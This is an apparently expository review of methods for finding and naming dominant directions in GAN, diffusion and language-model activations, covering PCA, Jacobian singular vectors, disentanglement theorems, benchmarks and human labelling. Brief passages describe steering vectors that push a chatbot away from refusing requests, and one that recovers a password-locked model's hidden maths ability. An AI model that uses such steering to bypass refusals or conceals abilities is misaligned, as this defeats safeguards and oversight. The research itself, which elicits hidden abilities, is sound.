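Suppose that having some property moves the activations a distance $d$, and that a share $p$ of the roles have it. Its variance across the roles is

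$$p(1-p)\,d^2 .$$

If half the roles are fantastical and $d = 10$, the variance is 25. If the list is changed so that only a tenth are fantastical, the variance falls to 9, even though the model is the same. Another property with $d = 8$, shared by half the roles, has a variance of 16 and would now rank first.

Prompts about emotions give a different first axis. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) ran PCA on 171 emotion vectors from a Gemma model. The first component explained 26.7 per cent of the variance and ran from cheerful and kind to terrified and hysterical. The second explained 13.4 per cent and separated agitated emotions such as outrage from quiet ones such as serenity. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence and arousal.

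The valence axis is fairly robust. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared 21 sets of vectors for six emotions, taken from different models and different stories or images. The first component's correlation with human ratings of valence had a median of 0.90 and ranged from 0.47 to 0.98. The second component matched arousal much less reliably. The first two components together held more than half of the variance in every set, but they would hold at least 40 per cent in any case, because six vectors have at most five components once PCA subtracts their mean.

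Even translating the prompts can change the direction of an axis. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed the difference-of-averages axis of Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. They used only 30 roles and 50 questions, but this made little difference in English, where their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one. Changing the language had a much larger effect, with similarity to the English axis ranging from 0.911 for Spanish (an angle of about 24 degrees) to 0.378 for Swahili (about 68 degrees).

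Sampling noise explains little of this. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, and correcting for that much noise would raise 0.378 only to about 0.41. Translation errors could explain more, since nobody checked the machine-translated prompts.

The turn had little practical effect. In a safety test in nine languages, steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis changed the rate of harmful answers by about two percentage points more than steering along the English axis. Wang and Ponce similarly found that directions far apart in a GAN can produce nearly the same edit. A threshold set in English transferred less well. The default activations in all 30 other languages fell below it, so applying it would alter the model's ordinary behaviour in all of them.

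### Directions that most change a later layer

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Deep Causal Transcoding*, looked for directions by their effect on the model. Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change in a later layer's activations when a vector $\theta$ enters the residual stream at an early layer, averaged over token positions and a set of prompts. In its simplest form, their original search fixed a length $R$ and looked for the unit vector $v$ that maximises

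$$\|\Delta(Rv)\|^2 .$$

It then looked for further vectors perpendicular to those already found. For small $R$, $\Delta(Rv) \approx R\,Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the early layer to the later one, so the first vector found is the leading right singular vector of $J$. For larger $R$, the result also depends on the network's curvature.

In their main experiments, Mack and Turner used layer 10 as the early layer and layer 20 as the later one. They chose layers far apart because the effect of a random vector tends to fade as it passes through a network, so a change that persists through ten layers is more likely to affect the text.

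Their later work approximates $\Delta$ with a small network. In the simplest case the network is linear, and fitting it amounts to taking the singular value decomposition of $J$, which they describe as essentially the method that Ramesh, Choi and LeCun applied to GANs. They expected it to work poorly in language models because singular vectors must be perpendicular, while the features a model uses probably are not.

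A small example shows the problem. Suppose a model responds to two features equally strongly, along the input directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which are 53 degrees apart, and that the two responses are perpendicular. Then

$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. The leading eigenvector lies halfway between the two features and activates both equally. The other strengthens one feature while weakening the other. Neither singular vector isolates a feature, although the Jacobian is exact.

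The version that Mack and Turner recommend uses an exponential function in place of the linear one:

$$\Delta(R\theta) \approx \sum_l \alpha_l \left(e^{\langle v_l, \theta\rangle} - 1\right) u_l .$$

Its objective rewards each $v_l$ for moving the later layer along its partner $u_l$, and penalises pairs that resemble each other. The resulting directions don't have to be perpendicular. The step length $R$ has to be large enough for curvature to matter, because for very short steps the problem reduces to the Jacobian. Finding 512 directions in a seven-billion-parameter model from one prompt took about 30 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

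Mack and Turner compared the versions by how far each one's best direction shifted a chatbot away from refusing unseen requests. The exponential version did best and the exact Jacobian did worst. They attributed the exact Jacobian's poor result to the requirement that singular vectors be perpendicular. That can't be the whole explanation, because an approximation that uses less compute, by first projecting the later layer onto 32 random directions, did better than the exact Jacobian even though its steering vectors are also perpendicular.

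Another test used a mathematics model that gave poor answers unless the prompt contained a password. The best direction raised its accuracy without the password from 3 to 23 per cent, about a third of its accuracy with the password. The search therefore found an ability that ordinary prompts did not reveal.

### Inspecting text

Mack and Turner inspected a direction by adding it to the model's activations and reading what the model wrote. In their earlier search, one vector made a chatbot answer a question about mining for diamonds as if it were about the video game Minecraft. One answer could be an accident, so they tried the vector on several ambiguous questions.

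Reading the output of 512 directions takes a long time, so for the main comparison the researchers ranked the directions automatically by how much each one raised the score of one chosen word relative to another. This finds the best direction for a behaviour that somebody has already thought of, but they still had to read the output to notice unexpected directions, such as one related to music theory. They did not measure how fluent the steered text was, but their impression was that the best directions did not harm its fluency.

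Different directions can also have the same name. Mack and Turner cite an earlier search that found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that made a small chatbot write code, even when the prompt had nothing to do with programming.

Text also responds less smoothly than an image. Suppose a model always picks the highest-scoring token, and the two best candidates have scores of 2.0 and 1.5. A step that raises the second score by 0.4 leaves the text unchanged, while one that raises it by 0.6 changes the word and the context for everything the model writes afterwards. The finished text therefore has no useful derivative, and researchers have to differentiate the scores or a later layer's activations instead. If the model draws its tokens at random, two responses will differ even without steering, so a reader needs several responses with and without steering to tell what the direction changed.

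### One prompt or a thousand

The Jacobian also depends on the prompt. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computed a modified Jacobian for one input at a time, holding the network's nonlinear terms fixed so that the matrix reproduces the model's output for that input. The matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate" could steer a sentence about a painting toward the bridge.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last layer over 1,000 prompts and many token positions to find directions that were not tied to one context. They argue that the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with the use of that concept in the current text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, multiplies the average $J$ by the matrix that turns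 the last layer into a score for each token. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so every direction is already labeled, but concepts that take more than one token have no direction of their own.

Averaging matrices can remove strong effects. Suppose that a direction raises some output by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The average Jacobian assigns it an effect of zero. Wang and Ponce averaged $J^\top J$ in their GANs, which would give 4, because squaring removes the sign. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* expresses the averaged effect of a unit vector $v$ as a product:

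$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v) .$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response, $\rho_\tau$ measures how well the responses agree across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how well they agree across contexts. A leading singular vector of the average must therefore have a strong and consistent effect.

None of these factors is the variance of the activations, so the leading directions can explain almost any share of that variance. The same paper compared these directions with principal components in four open models and found that the principal components had surprisingly large effects on the last layer. In Qwen3-14B, they matched the Jacobian directions from about the fifth onward. But a component's rank was a poor predictor of how strong or consistent its effects were.

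*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tested whether the strongly transmitted directions carry more of the meaning. In Gemma-2-2B, the singular values of the averaged Jacobian fell rapidly. Projecting each activation onto the leading 1,536 directions made concepts easier to detect from a few coordinates on one benchmark, but results on a second were more variable. Those directions are two thirds of the model's 2,304, so the experiment supports discarding the weakest third, but it doesn't show that a few dominant axes hold most of the meaning.

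## Why a dominant axis need not match one human concept

In both images and text, a dominant axis often changes something recognisable, but it seldom changes only one thing. In a simple case it would. Suppose a face generator has one code coordinate for hair colour and one for age. A unit step along them changes the image by 3 and 2 units respectively, and the two changes are perpendicular. Then

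$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the singular vectors are exactly hair colour and age. Now suppose that ageing also greys the hair, so the two changes overlap and have an inner product of 3. The off-diagonal entries become 3, and the leading axis turns 25 degrees from hair colour toward age. A unit step along it is now 0.91 of a hair colour step plus 0.42 of an age step.

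Treating a dominant axis as a single concept therefore requires three assumptions, each of which can fail. The concept must change the image a lot, its effect must be perpendicular to those of other concepts, and no other concept can have an effect of nearly the same size.

### Size depends on the chosen distance

As the comparison of blur and colour changes showed, using a different image distance can change which axis ranks first, even for the same generator. PCA similarly requires choosing which activations to analyse and in what units. Multiplying one activation by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred, which can make it the first component. SeFa rescales the rows of its weight matrix for this reason, but that rescaling is also a choice.

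A better distance measure would not fully solve the problem, because the largest changes aren't always the easiest to name. SeFa found no clean direction for eyeglasses, which are a small but obvious change. The 185 people in Wang and Ponce's study found the leading axes no easier to describe than random directions with longer steps. Size still helps rule out directions whose changes are too small to see, since people can't name those.

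### Perpendicular axes and correlated attributes

Older people tend to have greyer hair. Suppose that age and greyness, each measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.5 and affect a layer's activations equally strongly in perpendicular directions. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose age and greyness each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The first principal component makes people older and greyer, with a variance of 1.5. The second makes them older and less grey, with a variance of 0.5. Neither component changes age or greyness alone. Any positive correlation between two attributes of equal variance gives these same diagonal axes, so a weaker one wouldn't separate age from greyness.

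The Jacobian's left singular vectors can mix concepts in the same way. The coordinates of the random code are independent, so the correlation must come from the generator. If the generator is linear, $JJ^\top$ equals the covariance matrix above, and the left singular vectors are again the two diagonals.

These axes accurately describe how the faces vary. Someone who wants a typical older face might even prefer the first one to a pure age direction, but neither method returns a direction that changes only age.

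### Nearly equal axes

Two attributes can also mix because their effects are almost equally large. Take the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.98 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the off-diagonal entries, its axes would be the two coordinates. With them, the axes turn by an angle $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.01}{1 - 0.98} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = 22.5^\circ .$$

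If the second variance were 0.5 instead of 0.98, the same entries would turn the axes by only 1.1 degrees.

An off-diagonal entry of 0.01 can easily arise by chance. If two attributes are independent and have these variances, the covariance estimated from 10,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.01. A million samples, as in GANSpace, reduce the standard error to 0.001, and an error of that size would turn the axes by about 3 degrees. But more samples don't help if retraining the generator slightly changes the covariance itself.

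The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a perturbation can turn a subspace of eigenvectors. The limit is proportional to the size of the perturbation and inversely proportional to the gap between the subspace's eigenvalues and the rest (*Spectral Methods for Data Science*, 2020). *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) gives a version that requires a gap only in the true covariance matrix, not in the estimated one. The classical bound is useful mainly when the gap is large. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) derives bounds for smaller gaps by accounting for how the noise interacts with the eigenvectors.

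The theorem also explains why a group of axes can be more reliable than the individual axes in it. If the third eigenvalue in the example were 0.2, the plane of the first two axes would hardly move, even though the axes could rotate freely within it. An editor would find the same attributes somewhere in that plane, but not necessarily along the same axes.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, used this sensitivity to test whether the amount of variance or the meaning of a factor determines what a VAE separates. They slightly altered every image in dSprites and 3D Shapes to add variance along directions that mix factors such as shape and size, but left the factors themselves unchanged. The leading VAE methods then failed to separate the factors, although they had done well on the original images.

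In the example above, the variances along the two axes start at 1 and 0.98. Adding a variance of 0.02 along the diagonal between them, only about one per cent of the total, turns the axes by 22.5 degrees.

The altered images still contained enough information to recover the factors. A non-VAE method that also uses the order of images in time did as well as before. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that VAEs succeed on the standard datasets because the factors happen to line up with the local principal components. This is strong evidence against inferring an axis's meaning from its size, at least for VAEs, since the change affected the sizes but not the meanings.

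The arbitrary sign of an axis is a smaller problem, because reversing an axis doesn't change which attributes it mixes.

### Rotating a Gaussian

One might hope to avoid these problems by looking for statistically independent factors instead of large ones. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough. Let $z$ have two or more independent coordinates with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

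$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. Every new coordinate therefore depends on every old one, yet the new coordinates are also independent.

The idea is easiest to see with two independent standard normal variables. Define

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

This rotates and reflects a round cloud of points, so the cloud looks the same afterwards, and $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are again independent standard normal variables. If $z_1$ controlled age and $z_2$ controlled hair length, each new coordinate controls both.

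For other distributions, the proof converts each coordinate into a normal variable, rotates, and then reverses the conversion. For example, two variables that are uniform between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.9 and 0.5, which correspond to normal values of 1.28 and 0. The formulas above give 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. Repeating this for every point in the square produces a new pair of independent uniform variables.

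We can define a second generator, $G'(z') = G(f^{-1}(z'))$. It produces the same distribution of faces as $G$, so we cannot tell from any number of unlabelled photographs which generator has the "right" coordinates.

Rotating the codes doesn't affect the Jacobian method, because the right singular vectors rotate with them and still produce the same image changes. Other choices of $f$ do affect it. For example, the two-dimensional generator $G(z) = z$ stretches all directions equally, so it has no dominant axis. A second generator turns each code about the origin through an angle, in radians, equal to the code's distance from the origin. Because the cloud of codes is round, both generators' outputs have the same distribution. But at distance 1 the second generator's singular values are 1.62 and 0.62, so it has a dominant axis there. This axis comes from how the generator arranges its codes,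 not from the data.

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, using six kinds of VAE, seven datasets, six settings of each method's main parameter and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. Settings that had scored well on another dataset, by the same measure, matched or beat randomly chosen settings only 59 per cent of the time.

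### Assumptions that identify the factors

The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. An identifiability result proves that some set of assumptions leaves only one solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the factors.

The work on VAEs showed that diagonal noise favours perpendicular effects. When Rolínek and colleagues compared repeated runs of one $\beta$-VAE on dSprites, the runs whose decoders had more nearly perpendicular effects scored higher on disentanglement. The random seed may therefore matter partly because it affects how well the axes line up.

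Simon and colleagues' identifiability theorem on perpendicular effects applies to independent factors only if at most one is Gaussian, which excludes the rotation above. With uniform factors, the same rotation turns a square of codes into a diamond. When one new coordinate is near its limit, the other must be near the middle, so they are no longer independent and the rotated solution fails.

Their second theorem permits correlated factors if every combination of values can occur. Their example is altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, although someone can heat a room on a mountain. This answers part of the objection about age and grey hair. The two can be separate concepts despite their correlation, as long as some young people have grey hair and some old people don't. But the theorem requires the factors' effects on the image to be perpendicular, and greying is one of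 the ways ageing changes a photograph.

In Simon and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, penalizing overlapping effects helped networks recover the factors even when the factors were correlated. The 720 networks fitted the data about equally well with or without the penalty, but those trained without it consistently failed to recover the factors. This is expected from Locatello and colleagues' theorem, since a good fit alone doesn't identify the factors.

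Other results assume that each factor affects only a few outputs. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) describes experiments in which a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in a VAE decoder's Jacobian helped fix the rotation, and it provides a theoretical justification. For example, the absolute values in the columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ sum to 2. Rotating the columns by 45 degrees raises the sum to 2.83, so the penalty is lower for the original axes even though both effects are equally large. The paper proves its results for groups of coordinates, so one concept can occupy several dimensions.

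None of these results shows that the dominant axes of an ordinary GAN are its factors. They require their assumptions to hold throughout the generator, whereas PCA and the singular value decomposition return perpendicular axes for any matrix, even if the factors are not perpendicular.

### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, replaced the size criterion with a different one. They looked for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart, expecting such directions to change one thing each. The generator stays fixed, and each training step works as follows:

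1. Draw a random code $z$, a direction $a_k$ from the current set of $K$, and a signed distance $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6.
2. Generate the two images $G(z)$ and $G(z + \varepsilon a_k)$.
3. Have a second network, the reconstructor, estimate $k$ and $\varepsilon$ from the two images.
4. Adjust both the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the errors.

When only the direction was estimated, and not the distance, some directions turned every image into the same picture, which is easy to recognise but useless for editing. Estimating the distance as well prevents this.

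Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged the results. For each direction, they saw ten random images change, and they marked it as interpretable only if it had a consistent effect and changed a single, easily described factor. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of positive marks and the second is how often a reconstructor identified the direction:

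| Directions | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6% / 46% | 0% / 85% | 29% / 60% | 19% / 76% |
| Code coordinates | 0% / 48% | 0% / 89% | 22% / 82% | 66% / 66% |
| Learned | 47% / 88% | 26% / 99% | 30% / 90% | 69% / 85% |

The learned directions were far better for digits and anime faces, but practically no better than random directions for celebrity faces and barely better than the coordinate axes in BigGAN. Voynov and Babenko did not compare them with PCA or singular vectors, so we can't tell from their study whether the new criterion works better than choosing directions by the size of the change they produce.

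The table also shows that how easily directions can be told apart is a poor guide to whether people can interpret them. The reconstructor identified random directions in the anime model 85 per cent of the time, yet the assessors found none of them interpretable. Two directions can each mix several attributes and still be easy to distinguish if they mix them differently.

In BigGAN, the method found an unexpected direction that turns the background white and leaves the object in place. Voynov and Babenko used this direction to produce training data for a network that locates the main object in a photograph. But the method still depends partly on the size of the change a direction makes, because the reconstructor can't identify a direction if moving six units along it makes no visible difference.

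The learned directions don't have to be perpendicular. Voynov and Babenko found that perpendicular directions were more varied for anime faces and BigGAN, while the version without this constraint could find more directions in general. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (Schön, Selvan and Petersen, 2022) applied the method to chest scans. All versions found the same eight changes, such as body width and rotation, but requiring perpendicular directions made them more entangled. How much this constraint hurts therefore seems to depend on the data.

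### A test with known factors

Computer-generated datasets allow a more objective comparison, because the software that draws each picture records its factors. In *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) trained StyleGAN2 on four such datasets and compared GANSpace, SeFa, Voynov and Babenko's learned directions, and the singular vectors of the Jacobian from $w$ to deeper layers. They computed the Jacobian at a single point and averaged the results for three depths, one of which was the finished image.

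Each method supplied ten directions. The researchers then trained an encoder on 500,000 generated images to estimate an image's position along each direction, and ran it on the original dataset. For the main score they used the mutual information gap (MIG),

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I_k^{(1)} - I_k^{(2)}}{H_k},$$

where $K$ is the number of factors, $H_k$ is the entropy of factor $k$, and $I_k^{(1)}$ and $I_k^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest amounts of information that any coordinate contains about it. If a factor has an entropy of 2 bits, and the two best coordinates contain 1.2 and 0.4 bits about it, its gap is 0.4. A perfect score is 1.

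For the first three datasets, Khrulkov and colleagues trained eight GANs and evaluated each method five times per GAN. For Isaac3D they trained only one GAN. The table gives the mean MIG and standard deviation:

| Method | Cars3D (3 factors) | 3D Shapes (6) | MPI3D (7) | Isaac3D (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 ± 0.029 | 0.188 ± 0.070 | 0.160 ± 0.022 | 0.190 ± 0.01 |
| SeFa | 0.137 ± 0.017 | 0.216 ± 0.073 | 0.198 ± 0.030 | 0.448 ± 0.005 |
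| Jacobian singular vectors | 0.098 ± 0.058 | 0.398 ± 0.086 | 0.155 ± 0.053 | 0.352 ± 0.07 |
| Learned directions | 0.107 ± 0.050 | 0.160 ± 0.061 | 0.073 ± 0.039 | 0.140 ± 0.043 |

No method scored best on every dataset. Extending SeFa deeper into the generator nearly doubled its score on 3D Shapes but lowered it on the other datasets. The best average, 0.448, was less than half of a perfect score. In the best model for 3D Shapes, most directions isolated one factor almost perfectly, but shape and size remained mixed. The scores were still competitive with those of VAEs trained to separate the factors.

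A low MIG doesn't always mean that each axis mixes several factors. If two coordinates each track only the object's colour, the gap for colour is small even though neither is entangled. Khrulkov and colleagues also measured modularity, which is high when each coordinate depends on only one factor. In a test on PGGAN, the learned directions had the highest modularity (0.940) and the lowest MIG (0.106), while the singular vectors had the lowest modularity (0.900) and the highest MIG (0.138). *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also found that such measures don't always agree.

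*Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (Ren, Tao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on the first three datasets, with 25 runs per method. Of the four methods, the one with the best MIG on each dataset was the same as before: GANSpace on Cars3D, the singular vectors on 3D Shapes and SeFa on MPI3D. This agreement suggests that the differences are not just random variation and that the best measure of size depends on the dataset.

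The learned directions did not come first on any dataset in either comparison. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the directions are not ranked. PCA can produce hundreds of axes and keep the top ten, but the learning method had to learn exactly ten. Voynov and Babenko's results support this explanation. In BigGAN, 30 per cent of the assessors' marks were positive when the method learned 15 directions and 69 per cent when it learned 120, although larger sets often contained duplicates.

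Ren and colleagues had more success with DisCo, which uses a related criterion. It encodes the difference between the images before and after an edit, and trains the directions so that edits along the same direction have similar encodings across images and edits along different directions have dissimilar ones. It also rewards encodings in which a single coordinate responds. DisCo had a MIG of 0.179 on Cars3D, 0.512 on 3D Shapes and 0.222 on MPI3D, compared with 0.136, 0.356 and 0.183 for the best of the other four. SeFa did slightly better than DisCo on MPI3D by another measure.

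Dropping the size criterion therefore didn't help by itself, but it helped when the new criterion also required each direction to have a consistent effect. Some of DisCo's advantage may come from its encoder, which is trained jointly with the directions and also produces the coordinates that the benchmark scores.

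## How directions get their names

Photographs, unlike computer-generated datasets, come without a record of their factors, so someone usually has to look at edited images to name an axis. A careful inspection has five steps:

1. Generate five or ten samples at random and keep all of them, including the awkward ones.
2. Move each sample along the axis in both directions, in several steps, until the images break down.
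3. Look for a change that all the samples share, and write down everything else that changes too.
4. Choose the range of distances, and of layers or timesteps, over which the shared change is clear. Then pick a word or short description for it.
5. Apply the edit to new samples and check that the description still fits.

A program with a slider for each component, such as GANSpace's, makes the second and fourth steps quick. The last step is easy to skip. Suppose an edit adds a smile to only 60 per cent of faces. It will still add one to all of five random faces about 8 per cent of the time ($0.6^5$), so someone who checks 100 such axes on five faces each would give about eight of them an unreliable name. Testing each name on ten new samples would catch nearly all of these mistakes, because such an edit succeeds on all ten only 0.6 per cent of the time. Even so, ten successes out of ten are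 compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

*ICA Lens* (2026), which looks for independent components in language models, treats its labels as working hypotheses. Its inspection tool lets annotators check a component in more contexts, so they don't name it based on a few striking examples.

### Names that hide side effects

A name can describe one change correctly and still leave out a larger one. *NoiseCLR* (Dalva and Yanardag, 2023) learned 100 directions for Stable Diffusion from 100 unlabelled photographs of faces. Its training rewards a direction for changing the noise estimate in the same way across images and differently from the other directions. DisCo applied a similar criterion to GANs. Dalva and Yanardag then named the NoiseCLR directions themselves.

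Dalva and Yanardag used CLIP to score five directions, which they describe as "arbitrarily selected". The direction called "Child" raised the probability that CLIP assigned to "child" by 32.8 points, but it also lowered the probability of "Indian" by 37.7 points and of "Asian" by 14.1. By this measure, the edit changed people's apparent ethnicity more than their apparent age. They attribute this to biases in Stable Diffusion. A user who sees only the word "child" on a slider gets no warning that apparent ethnicity may change too. Because they scored only five of the 100 directions, it is hard to say how common such side effects are.

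*NoiseCLR* also reports a study in which 50 people rated edits from 1 to 5. Its method scored 2.65 for edit quality and 3.05 for leaving everything else unchanged, better than four competing methods but only around the middle of the scale. The participants knew what each edit was supposed to do, so their ratings don't show whether they would have given the direction the same name.

Some consistent changes have no short name. *CFM* (2026) asked annotators for a one- or two-word label for each of its visual concepts and let them answer "NA" if they had none. Clear labels were harder to find for high-level concepts than for very specific ones. Without an "NA" option, people inspecting a direction would be more likely to choose the nearest familiar word.

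### How long inspection takes

The work grows with the number of axes multiplied by the number of places where one can apply them. If one inspection takes two minutes, which is quick for five samples and a check on new ones, the totals are:

| What a person inspects | Inspections | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 axes, applied at all layers together | 50 | 1.7 |
| 50 axes, at each of 18 layers | 900 | 30 |
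| 512 axes, at each of 18 layers | 9,216 | 307 |
| 50 axes at a bottleneck, at each of 50 timesteps | 2,500 | 83 |
| 50 axes, at 3 layers and 50 timesteps | 7,500 | 250 |

Having three people judge each edit independently would triple these figures. In practice, researchers inspect only the leading axes or, like Haas and colleagues, assume that components of the same rank at different timesteps belong together. *LatentGandr* (2026) describes adjusting one slider by hand for each of StyleGAN2's 512 dimensions as infeasible. It computes principal components separately for different neighbourhoods of the latent space, which gives a user fewer sliders at a time but, as with Local Basis, more axes to name in total.

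### Collecting descriptions before choosing directions

In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021), Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues accepted that one direction usually changes several things. They asked people to describe every change they saw, then used the descriptions to compute a new direction for each word.

They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of places. Random directions in this model tend to alter many features at once, so they looked for steps that leave one layer nearly unchanged. If $G_l$ is the generator up to layer $l$, they searched for a unit vector $d$ that makes

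$$\|G_l(z+d) - G_l(z)\|^2$$

small, and kept the directions for different layers perpendicular. SeFa does the reverse, since it looks for the steps to which a layer responds most.

They found 20 directions at each of 64 codes and applied them to cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets), which gave 5,120 pairs of images. For each pair, they paid a Mechanical Turk worker six cents to write a sentence or two about what had changed, or about $307 in total. The descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts, of which 1,372 occurred more than once.

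To get from descriptions to directions, the researchers assumed that effects add up, so that the direction for "dark snow" is the direction for "dark" plus the direction for "snow". Let each row of $W$ stand for one description, with a 1 for every word it contains, and let the same row of $D$ hold the direction that the worker saw. The word directions are then the rows of the matrix $E$ that minimises

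$$\|WE - D\|^2 + \lambda\|E\|^2 .$$

For example, suppose people described the direction $(2, 3)$ as "dark, snow" and $(2, 1)$ as "snow". Without the second term, the regression would assign $(2, 1)$ to "snow" and $(0, 2)$ to "dark", although nobody saw a direction that only darkened the picture. The second term shortens the directions of rare words, for which there is little evidence.

Schwettmann and colleagues then tested the words on new people, who saw an image with four edited versions and chose the one that showed a given concept. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time:

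| Test | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| New codes, same kind of scene | 66% |
| A kind of scene not used to compute the direction | 39% |
| Two concepts combined | 44% |

The first result is good evidence that most of the names work, because the test used new images and the participants could have picked a wrong edit. The second result is much weaker, as participants recognised the concept in a new kind of scene only 39 per cent of the time, although the paper states that they did so most of the time. Some of these failures were unavoidable because the concept didn't suit the scene, such as kitchen appliances at a lake. The third test was harder than it looks because two of the three wrong answers contained one of the two concepts.

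How often people recognised a concept also depended on the type of word. Among the most frequent concepts, they recognised attributes 79 per cent of the time, objects 64 per cent and geometry, such as the camera angle, 47 per cent. Nearly all of those attributes were colours or words about light. People recognised "blue" every time in kitchens and lakes, but "wall" and "table" in kitchens only 13 per cent of the time, which is below chance. GANSpace's leading components mostly changed geometry, so single-word names seem to work best for changes that PCA tends to rank lower.

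The researchers also compared their starting directions with GANSpace's and with random ones, using 600 of each and ten descriptions per direction. People's descriptions of the same direction agreed least for GANSpace (0.343), more for random directions (0.375) and most for the researchers' own (0.393), as scored by an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. GANSpace's score below random is surprising, but its 600 directions probably included many low-ranking components. The comparison also used the same step length for every direction, while GANSpace's useful range differs from one component to the next.

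### Starting from the prompt

With a text-to-image model, researchers can choose a name first and then find the direction for it. *SCALEX*, from November 2025, runs Stable Diffusion on a written prompt and records the activations at the bottleneck as a vector. Because each vector comes from a known prompt, every direction has a name. Subtracting the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the vector for "a portrait of a woman" gives a direction for gender. When the researchers added this direction to pictures of a king, a farmer and a scientist, all three became women.

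The researchers add a small adapter, LCM-LoRA, which lets the model estimate the finished image in one step. They keep only the activations from that first estimate, so they don't have to choose among activations from different timesteps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, these are 1,280 channels on an 8×8 grid, or 81,920 numbers. Each prompt takes about a second. The directions come from the model with the adapter, but the published examples show that they also work without it.

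The main experiment asked which gender the model assumes for ten professions. Let $h_0$ be the vector for a prompt such as "a doctor examining an X-ray", and $h_f$ and $h_m$ the vectors for the same prompt with "female" or "male" added. The measure is

$$\Delta = d(h_f, h_0) - d(h_m, h_0),$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance. A positive value means that the neutral prompt lies closer to the male version. The researchers also generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to estimate how many showed women. Each cell gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 first and its larger successor SDXL second:

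| Profession | Images of women | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58% / 60% | −0.0003 / 0.0107 |
| Scientist | 42% / 33% | 0.0088 / 0.0172 |
| Chef | 12% / 3% | 0.0138 / 0.0185 |
| Doctor | 45% / 23% | 0.0170 / 0.0371 |
| Engineer | 2% / 7% | 0.0394 / 0.0428 |
| Pilot | 2% / 0% | 0.0470 / 0.0917 |

Across all ten professions, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.8 in both models, so the measure predicts quite well which professions each model draws as men. Chefs are the clearest exception. In both models, their $\Delta$ is smaller than the doctors', but there are far fewer women among the chefs drawn than among the doctors.

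Using CLIP to count the women seems safe, since it agreed with hand labels on 96 per cent of 1,800 images. The wording of the prompts matters more. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man", with pronouns or with a clause such as "who is a woman" gave similar results, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 across professions. The correlation was 0.72 for titles such as "Ms." and "Mr." SDXL was more sensitive to wording, with correlations of 0.66 for the clause and 0.50 for the titles. Some of the supposedly neutral prompts also specify a gender. One lawyer reviews documents "at his desk", and one teacher organises a trip "with her students". Both pronouns shift the average toward the stereotype, though probably only a little, since each profession has ten prompts.

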